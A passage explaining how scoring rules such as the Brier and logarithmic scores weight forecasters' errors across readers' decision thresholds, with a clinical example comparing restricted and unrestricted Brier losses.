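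The same reasoning applies to bounds. If the true probability is 0.6 and a forecaster reports only that it lies between 1/3 and 2/3, readers with thresholds of 0.2 or 0.9 can decide, but a reader with a threshold of 0.55 can't, and will choose wrongly if they use the midpoint. A forecaster who knows the reader's threshold can stop narrowing the bounds once the threshold falls outside them, but one who publishes for everyone has a reason to be more precise.

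Other scores give different weights to different thresholds. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. It divides the loss at each threshold t by t(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5. This score suits readers who must act on very small risks, and it heavily penalises forecasters who are almost certain and wrong.

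*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends choosing a measure to match the decision. When there is a single known threshold, it recommends measuring the results of applying that threshold. When a fixed number of cases can receive help, it recommends counting how many of the selected cases are the right ones. The Brier score suits independent decisions with a range of thresholds, and a restricted version covers only the thresholds people might plausibly have. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) similarly adjusts the score for clinical use because the ordinary version doesn't adequately measure how useful a prediction is to doctors and patients.

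The restriction can change which errors seem serious. Suppose doctors' thresholds are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.2, and a report rounds each patient's risk to the midpoint of one of three equal bins.

| True risk | Reported risk | Average loss, all thresholds from 0 to 1 | Average loss, thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0 |

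The ordinary Brier score penalizes the second error slightly more than the first. But the second error is harmless for these doctors, because they would treat the patient at either figure. The first error would lead more than half of them to treat a patient they should have left untreated.
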